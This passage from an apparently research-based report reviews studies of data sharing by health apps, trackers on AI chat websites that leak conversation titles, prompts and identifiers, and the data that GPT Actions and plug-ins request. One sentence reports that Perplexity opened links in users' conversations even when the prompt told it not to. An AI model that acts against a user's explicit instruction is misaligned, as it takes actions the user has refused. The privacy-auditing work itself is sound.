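The 79% includes apps that sent data only to their own developer or to a company that stored it for the developer, so it is not a rate of leaks as defined earlier. The researchers also deliberately chose apps that were likely to share data, and do not claim the sample represents medicine apps in general.

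Findings about which types of data an app sent are less certain than the finding that it sent something. When Continella and colleagues changed all the personal data at once in 100 popular apps, Agrigento flagged 46 apps, 42 of them correctly. When they changed only the phone number, they got 16 false alarms and no genuine leaks. If an app's traffic still varies for unexplained reasons, the variation looks like a response to whatever the tester just changed. Grundy and colleagues changed one item at a time, so a few of their 104 transmissions may be false alarms of this kind, although their 14 baseline runs should have kept the number down.

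### What approved and top-ranked apps had disclosed

England's National Health Service ran a Health Apps Library of approved apps. Developers had to declare any data their apps transmitted and show that they had registered with the data protection regulator. Huckvale and colleagues tested 79 of the library's 88 apps on iPhones and Android phones for six months from August 2013. They used the apps daily for some periods and only occasionally for others, to catch delayed transmissions.

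Seventy of the apps sent information to online services. Half of these apps sent strong identifiers, such as an email address or a full name, and 23 of those 35 did so without encryption. Four apps sent both identifiers and health information unencrypted.

Fourteen apps sent information to advertisers or marketers, although only six showed ads. Most of this came from tracking code in web pages that the apps downloaded and displayed, so an auditor who read only the apps' own code could easily have missed it. The researchers saw no app deliberately send advertisers a name or other strong identifier, but eight risked revealing users' health to advertisers or other third parties through search terms and page views.

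Of the 49 apps that transmitted data and had a privacy policy, 38 sent at least one item that the policy did not mention. No app sent anything that its policy had said it would not send.

In *Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps*, Huckvale, Torous and Larsen (2019) started with the first ten results for "depression" and for "smoking cessation" in the American and Australian app stores in January 2018. After removing duplicates, they had 36 apps, and they captured the traffic from two sessions with each. Thirty-three apps sent data to third parties. Of these, nine had no privacy policy, five had a policy that did not disclose the sharing, and three had a policy that denied it.

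Google and Facebook were the main recipients, with 29 apps sending data to one or both. Of those 29, 17 disclosed this according to the article's results, but only 12 did so accurately according to its summary.

Twenty-four apps sent an advertising identifier, nine sent a username or a fixed device identifier, and only two sent details of the user's health, one from a health diary and the other about substance use. But a recipient can learn something about a user's health even from an advertising identifier when it comes from an app for quitting smoking. Seven apps let people log in with a Facebook account, and these sent identifiers to Facebook whether or not the user chose to log in that way.

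### Health apps in 2025 and 2026

*Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (Jo, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) captured traffic in October 2025 from 20 Android apps for tracking periods, fertility and pregnancy. An experimenter worked through up to eight scripted sessions in each app, such as recording a period, a pregnancy or a pregnancy loss. The apps sent 7,829 requests to advertising services. The pregnancy sessions produced 2,663 of these, at least two and a half times as many as the sessions for any other kind of journal entry.

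Five of the 20 apps revealed roughly what the user was doing, for example by naming the page she was reading. Two of them, BabyCenter and What to Expect, sent advertising services the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the baby. What to Expect also revealed a pregnancy loss. In the session involving the loss, and no other, the field that normally held the user's stage was empty and another field held 17, apparently the week of the loss.

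The researchers read the app's code and concluded that this was probably an accident. The developer may have blanked the stage to hide a loss from advertisers, but the field was rarely blank otherwise, so the blank revealed the loss. The code also kept sending the week.

They found this by comparing sessions, much as in a differential test, but without repeated baselines. They checked the fields by eye for readable terms such as "preg" and tried simple decoding, such as Base64, on unreadable fields. They would have missed data disguised in more complicated ways, so their count is probably low. A readable term can also mislead. Another app, The Bump, sent requests that mentioned all three trimesters, although the fictional user was in her first, because it fetched advertisements for pages she never opened.

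Georgiou and colleagues captured traffic from mental health apps in July and August 2026. All 20 of the apps they could fully use contacted at least one tracker. Fourteen contacted an advertising service or an attribution service, which identifies the advertisement that led someone to install an app. Talkie, an AI companion app, contacted 13 tracking services. In apps with a chatbot, the researchers also typed in a unique phrase, called a canary, to see where the text was sent. In the five apps where they could both enter the phrase and decrypt the traffic, the phrase reached the app's own servers, as one would expect. The researchers did not examine which identifiers each tracker received.

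| Traffic captured | Study | Apps | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | Huckvale and colleagues | 79 accredited apps | 14 sent information to advertisers or marketers |
| 2017–18 | Grundy and colleagues | 24 medicine apps | 17 sent user data to developers or other companies |
| 2018 | Huckvale and colleagues | 36 depression and smoking apps | 33 sent data to third parties, 2 of them health details |
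| 2025 | Jo and colleagues | 20 fertility apps | 5 revealed users' activity to advertising services, 2 of them the stage of pregnancy |
| 2026 | Georgiou and colleagues | 20 mental health apps | All contacted trackers, 14 of them for advertising or attribution |

Sharing does not appear to have fallen in these figures, but each team chose different apps and counted different things, so we can't rule out a fall. The closest comparison is between the mental health apps of 2018 and 2026. Nearly all of them contacted outside companies, although the researchers mostly could not see what the 2026 apps sent. A much larger study may give a better answer. According to Georgiou and colleagues, Girish and colleagues are about to publish an analysis of 1,548 Android health and fitness apps, 57% of which sent health data with persistent identifiers to third parties.

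Encryption has probably improved since 2013. The AI health chatbots studied in *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) sent their data over HTTPS, though they also contacted many third parties. However, *Your Doctor is Spying on You* (Stevenson and Das, 2025) scanned the code of 272 health apps, without capturing traffic, and reported that 42 transmit unencrypted data.

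*Bad Diagnosis* (Myers, De Carli and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, examined more than 10,000 health apps but looked for data collection only in the roughly 7% that showed users a consent form, so it provides little evidence of how common sharing is. About one in 14 of the apps with a consent form collected identifiers beyond what the user had agreed to. Myers and colleagues also criticise the earlier large audit by Tangari and colleagues, which could not read pinned traffic or detect hashed identifiers. That audit also relied on Google Play's categories to find health apps, and nearly 30% of the apps in those categories are not health apps by Myers and colleagues' definition.

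### What a traffic test assumes

A tester who applies results from one phone to other users has to assume that the same version of an app, given the same input, sends the same data. This is reasonable for most trackers, but app versions change quickly. Georgiou and colleagues downloaded their apps in July 2026, and by July 28 Google Play had updated seven of them. Grundy and colleagues also warn that the apps they tested at a single point in time may have changed their practices since.

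The tester must also use the feature that sends the data. For example, researchers could see What to Expect reveal a pregnancy loss only by simulating one. Testers cannot reach some features at all. Five of the 25 mental health apps that Georgiou and colleagues collected required an access code from an employer, clinic or other organisation, so the researchers saw only what those apps did before login. Jo and colleagues had to leave out Flo and Clue, two of the best-known period trackers, because they could not sign in on their test system.

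The studies by Grundy, Jo and Georgiou and their colleagues also each tested no more than 25 apps, all on Android, so we can't conclude much from them about iPhones or about health apps as a whole. None of these researchers could follow the data past the first server it reached. In 2018, 12 of the 36 depression and smoking apps sent data to their own developers, but Huckvale and colleagues could not tell whether the developers passed it on.

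Researchers can see less of what happens beyond that first server when an app uses AI services. Georgiou and colleagues could see Rocky, an AI coaching app, send the text of each coaching message to an Amazon text-to-speech service, because the phone contacted Amazon directly. Rosebud, a journaling app, sends entries to AI models from its own servers, so the researchers could not observe those requests. Most of an assistant's tool calls also come from its provider's servers, so capturing a phone's traffic would miss them too.

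Differential analysis is also harder with assistants because an outside tester usually can't control the randomness in their replies. Agrigento can hold an app's random numbers constant because the app generates them on the tester's phone, but a language model usually runs on the provider's servers. Suppose an assistant leaves the diagnosis out of a calendar entry in 14 baseline runs, then includes it in the fifteenth run, after the tester makes her change. She can't tell whether her change caused the difference or the model would have included the diagnosis anyway. She would have to run both versions many times and compare how often the diagnosis appears.

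## Testing AI chat websites and apps for trackers

Testers can capture traffic from an assistant's website or phone app much as they would from a health app. Websites are easier to test because the browser's developer tools show each request already decrypted. Three research teams tested chat services in spring 2026, and each found some that sent parts of conversations to advertising or analytics companies.

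### How the three teams ran their tests

Jazlan and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, opened new accounts on 20 popular chat websites in April. They typed "pregnancy test near me" into each one and recorded the traffic in Chrome from when the page loaded until the reply was complete. They chose Chrome because it lacked the built-in tracking protection of Safari and Firefox, so the recordings would show what the websites were set up to send.

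The researchers then searched the recordings for the conversation's content and data identifying the user. The content included the question, the reply, keywords such as "pregnancy", and the conversation's title and web address. The identifying data included the test account's name, email address and cookies, which are small files that a website stores in a browser to recognise it later.

To catch text that a tracker had encoded or hashed, the team decompressed the captured messages, decoded common formats such as Base64, and searched for many versions of each item. They searched for the email address in upper and lower case, in several encodings, compressed, and hashed with standard functions such as SHA-256. Case matters because "Anna@example.com" and "anna@example.com" have completely different hashes.

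The search could still miss data that a tracker had disguised in an unusual way or reduced to a category such as "family planning", so the team's figures are minimums.

Seventeen of the 20 services contacted third parties, which belonged to 47 companies. Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted only domains with the same owner. Contact alone is not a leak, since one of the 47 was Stripe, which handles payments. But 15 services sent the address or identifier of the conversation to an outside company, and three sent readable conversation text to a session-replay service. (The 15 seem to include Gemini, whose traffic went only to Google, so 14 may be the better figure.)

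A test that ends with the first reply can miss trackers triggered by later actions, so *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) used longer sessions. The Stony Brook University team tested 42 websites from the eastern United States between May 6 and 20, including 25 general chat services and 17 that specialised in health, law or education. On the general services, the researchers created an account, asked about the weather in a city, opened a new chat to ask for a dentist there, and moved between the two conversations. On the health services, they described symptoms of anxiety and an interest in medication. They accepted cookies wherever a service asked.

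Twenty-one services sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact prompt. (Both numbers count iAsk, an education service, and its mental health companion separately, although the total of 42 counts them as one.)

A traffic recording can show that a conversation's title went to Meta, but not which action triggered the request or where the tracker found the title. To find out, Bekos and colleagues used VisibleV8, a modified version of the Chromium browser that logs the calls a page's scripts make to the browser. They ran separate sessions in which the user submitted a question, opened an older conversation, deleted a conversation, scrolled, or clicked an unrelated button. If a title reached Meta only in the session where the user opened an older conversation, opening it was the trigger. The log also showed which script had read the title and how.

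The researchers tested nine of the general services this way. Six leaked the conversation's title or the prompt as soon as the user submitted a question, and all nine did so when the user opened an older conversation. Scrolling and clicking added no new recipients. On Writesonic, a writing assistant, even deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics.

The third team, at the Spanish research institute IMDEA Networks, tested fewer services under more conditions. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, covers nine services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, the team ran the tests in Spain in May, typing health questions into Chrome and into apps on an Android phone. They ignored, rejected or accepted cookies, and used the services as guests,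 with free accounts and with paid ones. All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking service. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps sent out conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots.

| | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | April 2026 | May 2026, eastern US | May 2026, Spain |
| What they tested | 20 websites | 42 websites | 9 websites and 8 Android apps |
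| What the user did | Asked one question | Asked two questions and moved between chats | Asked health questions and shared some chats |
| Cookies | Not varied | Accepted | Ignored, rejected or accepted |
| Main result | 15 sent a conversation address or identifier, 3 sent readable text | 21 sent titles, 9 sent exact prompts | 6 websites and 3 apps sent addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots |

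### How trackers collect parts of a conversation

Most chat services use a model to write a title for each conversation from the user's question, and they usually make it the title of the web page as well. When the IMDEA team asked Grok about early signs of Parkinson's, Grok titled the conversation "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms", according to MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026).

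A tracker on a shop's website collects page titles such as "Men's Running Shoes" so the shop's owner can count how many people viewed each page. On a chat website, the page title summarizes what the user asked, and the same script collects that summary. In the tests by Bekos and colleagues, trackers such as Google Analytics got the page's title from the browser on eight of the nine services. Meta's tracker instead read the title's text from the page's code. The two methods would look the same in a traffic recording, but a developer needs to know which one a tracker uses in order to block it.

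Opening an older conversation caused so many leaks because of how chat websites are built. When the user switches conversations, the website changes the address and title without loading a new page. Trackers count this as a new page view and send the new title. They can also send a title after the first question if the service creates it quickly enough, as Kimi, Genspark and DeepSeek did.

Page addresses can contain the user's prompt too. You.com put the whole prompt in the address, and Google's advertising scripts collected it from there. For each prompt, You.com sent Google an average of 92 requests containing the text. Perplexity put roughly the first 30 characters of the prompt in the address, according to LeakyLM, an early account of the IMDEA team's findings that appeared in May.

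Session-replay services collect much more. Microsoft Clarity, which appears in both of the American studies, collects a page's visible text and the contents of its forms. Jazlan and colleagues saw Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn send Clarity both the question and readable parts of the reply. The text sent from ChatOn included the advice that most pharmacies, such as CVS and Walgreens, carry home pregnancy tests. Bekos and colleagues found that on Writesonic and ZenoChat, Clarity had collected the question from the input box before the service produced a title.

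Session replay can work without sending readable chat text. Microsoft's own Copilot also uses Clarity, but Jazlan and colleagues saw it send only message identifiers and the order of the messages.

Some analytics tools record clicks. On Manus, a tool called Amplitude logged the text of whatever the user clicked, so it received the title of an old conversation when the user clicked on it in the sidebar.

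The map on Genspark is harder to judge than a tracker because the user had asked for something nearby and might reasonably expect the service to look up places on a map. But Google did not need her exact question to draw the map. Jazlan and colleagues suggest that Genspark could find the places on its own server and give Google only their coordinates.

Customer-support widgets, the chat bubbles in the corner of a page, also send data before anyone uses them. Claude and Le Chat, Mistral's assistant, both used a widget from Intercom. As soon as the page loaded, the widget sent Intercom the user's name, email address and account number, though a support company needs to know who a user is when she asks for help. On Claude, it also sent the page title, which contained a keyword from the user's question.

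Phone apps had fewer of these problems in the IMDEA tests. The Android apps for ChatGPT and Claude sent conversation identifiers to Datadog, a company that monitors software performance. Perplexity's app sent a user's prompt to Wingify, which helps companies compare versions of their products. Wannenmacher (2026), in *KI-Chatbots*, lists these data transfers by service and notes that the researchers could not capture enough of the Gemini app's traffic to analyse it.

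As with the NHS-approved health apps, much of the traffic came from web pages displayed inside the apps. Rijo reports that these pages accounted for 71% of the distinct addresses the apps contacted.

### Leaks from health, legal and education services

Specialised services were not consistently better or worse than general ones. Eight specialised services leaked titles, and five of those eight also leaked exact prompts. Specialised services made fewer requests per prompt than general ones, 353 compared with 540, but sent a larger share of them to trackers, about 40% compared with 22%.

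The seven health services made the fewest tracker requests, and only 3% of those requests carried a title, prompt or email address. iAsk's companion mode is the only health service in the list of leaks that Bekos and colleagues published. Its leaked prompts included "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately", and it also sent the email address without hashing it.

Education services leaked the most, largely because of SciSpace, a tool for reading research papers, which made about 80% of that group's leaking requests. AI Lawyer made nearly all of the leaking requests in the legal group. The test covered only 17 specialised services, and one or two of them strongly affected the results, so the results are little evidence about health chatbots in general.

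### When an address gives away the conversation

Trackers received the web addresses of conversations more often than the text. These addresses usually end in a random identifier and don't reveal the subject. A third party that receives an address can use it to read the conversation only if it opens the conversation for people other than the user.

LeakyLM compares the default settings of four services:

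| Service | Conversation by a guest | Conversation by a user with an account |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Anyone with the address can open it | Anyone with the address can open it, unless the user restricts access |
| Perplexity | Anyone with the address can open it | Only the user can open it, unless she shares it |
| ChatGPT | Only the user can open it, unless she shares it | Only the user can open it, unless she shares it |
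| Claude | No guest access | Only the user can open it, unless she shares it |

If Grok sends Meta the address of an ordinary conversation, Meta can read that conversation. If Claude sends Intercom an address, Intercom learns that a particular user returned to a particular conversation, but anyone who opens the address gets a login page. LeakyLM says the address Intercom receives is enough to access the conversation, which is consistent with its own table only if the user has shared that conversation.

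Cornelißen (2026) points out in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* that a conversation's identifier is enough for a company to work out the full address, since the rest of the address is standard. The identifier also lets the company link several events to the same conversation, even if it can never open that conversation.

All nine services in the IMDEA study let people open shared conversations without logging in. Trackers from a total of nine companies ran on the shared pages, and those companies could see the whole conversation on any page where their trackers ran.

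Grok's shared pages sent some of the conversation text directly to TikTok. When someone posts a link on social media, the app often shows a preview with a picture, which it gets from hidden tags in the linked page. For each shared conversation, Grok created a screenshot and put the screenshot's address and the text of a message into these tags. TikTok's tracker read the tags and sent their contents to TikTok. In an example MacSouverain reproduced, the user had asked about a biopsy result after a doctor mentioned "stage 2". TikTok received this only if a visitor to the shared page accepted cookies, a choice the person who wrote the question didn't control.

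The researchers showed that tracking companies could open people's conversations, because the companies received the addresses and the addresses worked. *LeakyLM*, by the IMDEA team, reported no evidence that trackers had read conversations, and Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* reported the same in October.

The researchers also planted test links in Grok conversations to see whether anyone would follow them. The links received 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries, according to Cornelißen. This suggests that people or programs outside the team had obtained the conversations' contents, but it doesn't show that they got them from a tracker. The chat service could also have opened the links. Perplexity, for example, repeatedly opened test links in its users' conversations, even when instructed not to in the prompt.

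### How trackers link a conversation to a person

A title such as "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms" is more revealing when the company that receives it knows who asked. Trackers recognise a browser by its cookies, and an email address can connect that browser to a named person.

Bekos and colleagues found that 13 general services leaked titles or prompts, and that 11 of these also sent the user's email address to a tracker. On eight of the 11, at least one company received both the email address and part of the conversation. Writesonic and You.com sent both in the same request. Four others sent them separately but with the same identifier, so the company could match them. The researchers found no shared identifier on Kimi and PolyBuzz, though a company might still match the requests by the user's IP address.

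All eight specialised services that leaked also sent the user's email address. AI Lawyer sent it to Meta and to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in the same request as the conversation's title. A user who asks such a service about her immigration status could therefore give an advertising company a summary of her question and a way to identify her.

Many services hash the email address before sending it, but the recipient can still match it. SeaArt sent a hashed address to TikTok, and Perplexity sent one to Singular, a marketing company. The hash stays the same if the user clears her cookies or changes browsers, so an advertising company can use it to identify her for longer than it could with a cookie.

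The recipients were often the same few companies that appear in the health-app studies. Google received more than 40% of the tracker traffic from the 25 general services, and Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta together received more than 70%. A user who switches chat services may therefore still send data to the same tracking company.

### Cookie choices, paid accounts and private modes

Rejecting cookies helped on some services. On Claude, it stopped Meta's tracker, the data sent to Datadog, and a relay that Anthropic had set up to forward events to 11 advertising and analytics platforms. It didn't stop Intercom's support widget, because Anthropic classed it as necessary. LeakyLM found that the widget sent Intercom the address of the current page about every two minutes, which gave the company a timed record of the conversations the user visited.

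Perplexity continued to send conversation URLs and email addresses to Datadog after the user rejected cookies. Mistral gave users no way to refuse having their data sent to Intercom, and the Android apps showed no cookie banner. MacSouverain reports that rejecting cookies on Grok did stop the tracking of a user's own conversations. The same research team had earlier found that Grok contacted Google Analytics whatever the user chose, so xAI may have changed the website between the two tests.

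Across the nine services, 80.8% of third-party services remained active after a rejection, according to Rijo. This figure counts the third-party services that a website contacted, whether or not they received anything from a conversation, so it does not mean that 80.8% of conversation data still leaked. Cornelißen gives a more useful number: trackers continued to collect data on four of the nine services. The researchers also found no clear difference between free and paid accounts, so paying did not reliably prevent tracking.

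The evidence on private modes conflicts. These modes, which some services call temporary or incognito chats, generally keep a conversation out of the user's history and memory. Jazlan and colleagues tested them on seven services and found that none sent content or identity to third parties. They counted 178 pairings of a chat service with a third-party domain in normal chats and 13 in private ones.

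That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 178 pairings come from all 20 services, while the 13 come only from those that offer a private mode. SeaArt and Genspark, which contacted some of the largest numbers of advertisers, have no private mode, so they add only to the 178. But the lack of observed content or identity leaks in private mode doesn't depend on this comparison.

LeakyLM, however, warned users of Perplexity, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT that private modes had not protected them. Its tables separate results by account type and cookie choice but not by privacy mode, so it is unclear which leaks the researchers saw in private chats.

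Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Jazlan and colleagues began recording when the private chat started, to exclude traffic from the normal page that the user sees first. On Claude, Intercom's widget sends the user's name and email address when that page loads, so the private recording could have missed them. A recording of one question might also end before the widget's next two-minute update. Private modes probably do reduce tracking during the chat, but users who have to log in on an ordinary page have often been identified before they switch.

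### Why the studies disagree about ChatGPT

The teams sometimes counted the same traffic differently. Jazlan and colleagues treated Google Analytics as a platform party on Gemini, so they reported no third parties there. Oliveira and colleagues counted it as a tracking service wherever it appeared. Both teams saw Gemini send conversation titles to Google Analytics. A user may have good reason to object to this even though the data never leaves Google.

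The results for ChatGPT differ in ways that definitions can't explain:

| Test | When and where | Accounts | What ChatGPT sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazlan and colleagues | April 2026 | New account | Conversation identifier |
| LeakyLM | Published in May 2026, by the Spanish team | Guest, free and paid | Title and address to Google Analytics, for free accounts only |
| Bekos and colleagues | May 6–20, 2026, eastern US | Free | Title to Meta, email address to Google |
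| Oliveira and colleagues | May 2026, Spain | Guest, free and paid | Address and identifiers to Datadog |

In the first Spanish test, the title went to Google Analytics only when a user had logged in to a free account. But account type cannot explain why the same team did not report that flow in its later test, which also included free accounts. OpenAI probably changed the website between the two tests, or was testing a tracker on only some of its users. LeakyLM mentions such experiments as one reason ChatGPT might contact different trackers for different people.

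The two tests in May are harder to reconcile. Both included free accounts, but only the American team saw titles go to Meta. Location could explain the difference, because services often load different trackers in Europe, where the law on consent is stricter. The teams may also have tested on different days, and OpenAI was changing its trackers that month. Nobody tested the same kind of account in both countries on the same day, which would have separated the two explanations.

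The type of email address used to register might affect how often a service leaks data. Bekos and colleagues registered one account with Gmail and another with an address on their own mail server. ChatGPT, Kimi, ZenoChat and Manus leaked roughly 12 to 24 times as often with the Gmail account, while You.com, Writesonic and Genspark leaked more with the non-Gmail account. They ran only one session with each account, so these differences could be due to chance.

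The studies also conflict about session replay. SeaArt, which sent conversation text to Clarity in April, does not appear in the May study's list of leaks. Genspark and ChatOn appear there only for leaking titles. The services may have changed their settings after the first test, or the second team may have missed some text. That team describes searching for prompts and titles only in their original form and in the encoding used for web addresses, while Jazlan and colleagues also decompressed the messages. But the second team found prompts in Clarity's traffic on other services, so compression may not explain the difference.

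None of these lists shows users what a particular chat service sends today. They are more reliable as evidence of how leaks happen, because three separate teams found page titles and addresses going to the same kinds of trackers.

### What providers changed

While Bekos and colleagues were still working on their study, ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that had been collecting conversation titles. The researchers confirmed the removal before submitting their article, and they notified the other services that had leaked data. TheLawGPT, a legal assistant, changed its tracker's settings to stop the leak. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the report to their teams, and Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged receiving it.

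Perplexity stopped sending conversation addresses to Meta on April 3, shortly after a user sued it. LeakyLM does not attribute the change to its researchers. The IMDEA team wrote to xAI about Grok on April 17 and had received no answer as of its September manuscript. According to Cornelißen, Grok conversations were still open by default to anyone with the address as of September 10. Removing a tracker does not fix this, because people can still get the address in other ways.

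A provider can often stop a leak in every conversation by changing its website once, without removing all its analytics. It can give every conversation page the same title, such as "Chat", and show the descriptive title only in the sidebar. That would have prevented most of the title leaks in the VisibleV8 tests, though not the one on Manus, where Amplitude read the sidebar. Masking the text on the page would prevent leaks through session replay.

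### Why the health-app method works for trackers

Such a fix is possible because trackers on chat pages run on fixed code. The model may title one conversation "Finding a pharmacy" and another "Pregnancy tests nearby", but a script that reads the page title sends either title to the same company. According to Rijo, the IMDEA team analysed each combination of settings only once because its pilot runs gave consistent results.

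The method needs one change because the model generates the title. A tester can't know the title in advance, so a search for "pregnancy" could miss it. Bekos and colleagues therefore recorded the title the service had created and searched the traffic for it. Once they found it in a request to Meta, they could reasonably conclude that other titles would also go to Meta under the same conditions.

Those conditions include the user's country, account, cookie choices and actions on the page, and a provider can change its trackers at any time. Tests of health apps have similar limits, so they are a good precedent for testing trackers on chat websites and in chat apps. A chat title captured in a test is evidence of where later titles will be sent, even though a model writes a new one for each chat.

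## Testing plug-ins, browser extensions and connected tools

Trackers on a chat page run fixed code, but the model writes each request to a plug-in. A tester needs to know what data the plug-in requests and what the model sends, and capturing traffic on the user's device usually reveals neither.

### What a plug-in declares and what the user grants

The developer of a plug-in publishes a declaration of the tools it offers. For each tool, the declaration gives a name, a description in ordinary language, and parameters, which are the fields the model can fill in. All 1,856 tools examined in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) had these three parts. A pharmacy chain might declare a tool like this:

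| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | find_pharmacy |
| Description | Finds nearby pharmacies and their opening hours |
| Parameter "postcode" | Text, required: the area to search |
| Parameter "reason" | Text, optional: why the user needs a pharmacy |

The provider's software adds the declaration to the model's context. If the user asks for a late-night pharmacy, the model uses the description to decide whether the tool would help, then looks for text that fits each parameter. The program the user is working in can hold the call until she approves it, according to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security. She doesn't have to mention the plug-in for the model to call it. Once a user has connected an app, ChatGPT can call it in any chat where the model judges it relevant, as Wang, Jha and Lin explain in *Confused ChatGPT* (2026).

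Some plug-ins also need access to the user's account with another company. Under a system called OAuth, she signs in with that company and approves a list of scopes, which are permissions such as reading her calendar. The company then issues a token that the assistant presents with each call. Claude requests the scopes that a plug-in lists as required. If the plug-in lists none, Claude requests those published by the company's sign-in server, and Anthropic warns that these may be broader than the plug-in needs. When a user connects a plug-in to ChatGPT, OpenAI tells her what types of data it may share and shows her the plug-in's privacy policy.

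Users grant both app permissions and scopes in advance, and either can allow more than a task requires. But a scope limits only what the assistant can do in the user's account at the other company, not what information it sends that company. An Android app with permission to read the phone's location gets only the location, whereas the pharmacy's "reason" field can contain anything from the model's context, including a diagnosis or a relative's name.

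### How to see calls that bypass the user's device

According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, Claude calls remote plug-ins from Anthropic's servers, even when the user is on the desktop or phone app. Local MCP servers are an exception. These plug-ins run on the user's own computer, so a tester can capture their network traffic there.

Capturing the browser's traffic has the same limitation. The researchers behind *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) intercepted requests from ChatGPT's web page, but a request from the page to OpenAI shows what a plug-in received only if OpenAI includes those details. A tester has four other options:

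| Method | What the tester can learn | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read declarations | What data thousands of plug-ins ask for | What the model sends |
| Run her own plug-in | Exactly what the model sends to it | What the model sends to other plug-ins |
| Use a logging gateway | Requests to real plug-ins, and their replies | Plug-ins she can't route through the gateway |
| Get the provider's logs | Calls in ordinary use, across many users | Anything the provider withholds |

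*A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) describes three roles for MCP software. One is the gateway, which relays messages between an assistant and a plug-in. The tester gives the assistant the gateway's address instead of the plug-in's, and the gateway records each request, forwards it and records the reply. This works where users can add a plug-in by its address, as paying Claude users can. It probably doesn't work for most plug-ins in a provider's directory, because the provider has already set their addresses.

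The provider's logs would be the best evidence. Anthropic says it records all the data sent in tool calls and all the replies, so it could measure, without running an experiment, how often Claude sends a diagnosis to a booking service. An outside researcher would need Anthropic's cooperation, and the logs contain the private information she is trying to protect.

Sending calls through the provider's servers has one privacy advantage. Anthropic doesn't forward users' IP addresses or account identifiers to plug-ins, so the pharmacy doesn't automatically get the kind of persistent identifier that a tracker collects. The pharmacy can still identify users who sign in or whose names the model writes into a parameter.

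### What GPT Actions asked for

The largest audits of plug-ins have relied on declarations. They cover GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people can make without writing code. A GPT can include Actions, an earlier kind of plug-in that connects it to outside services.

*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) covers 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions collected in May 2024. OpenAI offered no complete list, so the researchers gathered links from 13 directories and downloaded each GPT's declaration. Developers described the same data in many ways. For example, one asked for a "city" and another asked, in French, for the name of a municipality. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the descriptions into 145 types of data. In a manual check of 2,013 descriptions, it had chosen the right type about 92% of the time.

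Only 4.6% of GPTs had an Action. Half of the Actions collected at least five items of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. Of the GPTs with Actions, 9.1% had one that requested security credentials such as passwords or access keys, which OpenAI prohibited. Medical and fitness data appeared in about 0.3%.

Health information could still leak through broader fields. Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggested recipes, had two Actions. One, from the recipe service Spoonacular, collected the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. The other, from the advertising service Adzedek, collected the user's entire query, including health details it did not need. Because the two Actions shared a context, the advertiser could receive facts the user had given to get a recipe.

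Another advertising Action, AdIntelli, appeared in 3.5% of GPTs with Actions. It collected each GPT's name and description, along with keywords from the conversation. A company present in several GPTs could combine a user's question to a recipe GPT with one she asked a travel GPT, if it could recognise her in both. Wu and colleagues describe such tracking as a potential risk and did not observe AdIntelli following anyone.

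These figures, like counts of what a health app's code could collect, don't show what data anyone actually sent. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that descriptions may miss data that an Action collects only while running.

### What three test plug-ins received

In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026) also studied declarations, and ran their own plug-ins to see what the model sent.

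The researchers started with 343,122 GPTs, of which 8,192 had at least one Action, and could reliably extract the parameters of 5,286. These GPTs had 44,102 parameters in total. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise personal information, and it put 35% of the parameters in that category.

That percentage depends on a broad definition. Web addresses and language settings make up about a third of the personal parameters, and many of them reveal little. Another third are fields that could hold a whole prompt or conversation. These are more worrying because they can contain almost anything. Only 98 parameters were explicitly for medical history.

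For the live test, the researchers copied three Actions from their collection and ran them on their own servers, which displayed all incoming data. They then chatted with each GPT and compared what they had typed with what the server received.

| Test plug-in | What it asked for | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Weather-Echo | A location | The location exactly as the user typed it, or nothing if she gave none |
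| Conversation-Echo | The user's original text, with names and other sensitive details removed | The full prompt, with nothing removed |
| LeetCV | Contact details, salary, past jobs and other facts for a CV | Every requested fact that appeared in the prompt |

The first result is reassuring because ChatGPT sent the weather service only what the user had typed, without adding an estimate of her location from her IP address.

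The second test showed that a developer can't rely on an instruction to the model. The original Action's developer had asked for names to be replaced with asterisks, apparently expecting ChatGPT to do it, but ChatGPT sent the names anyway. When Carrillo and colleagues left out the field for the original text, the server received none of the conversation, so the risk came from declaring that field.

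LeetCV shows how a long list of fields can increase the data sent, since the model tried to fill them all. That was appropriate for a CV, but a booking service with the same list would probably receive facts it did not need.

The researchers found nothing in the requests that would link one session to another, but they couldn't rule out such a link for other Actions. It is therefore uncertain whether a service like AdIntelli could have followed a user between GPTs if she had not signed in. They tested only three plug-ins by hand, and their results show what a model may send, not how often it will.

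### Data that no privacy policy mentioned

OpenAI required each Action to link to a privacy policy. Wu and colleagues found that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, though nearly half disclosed most of it, at least in vague terms. None of the policies the team could read disclosed collecting health data. Some links led to an empty page, and a few to a tracking pixel, an invisible image that records visits.

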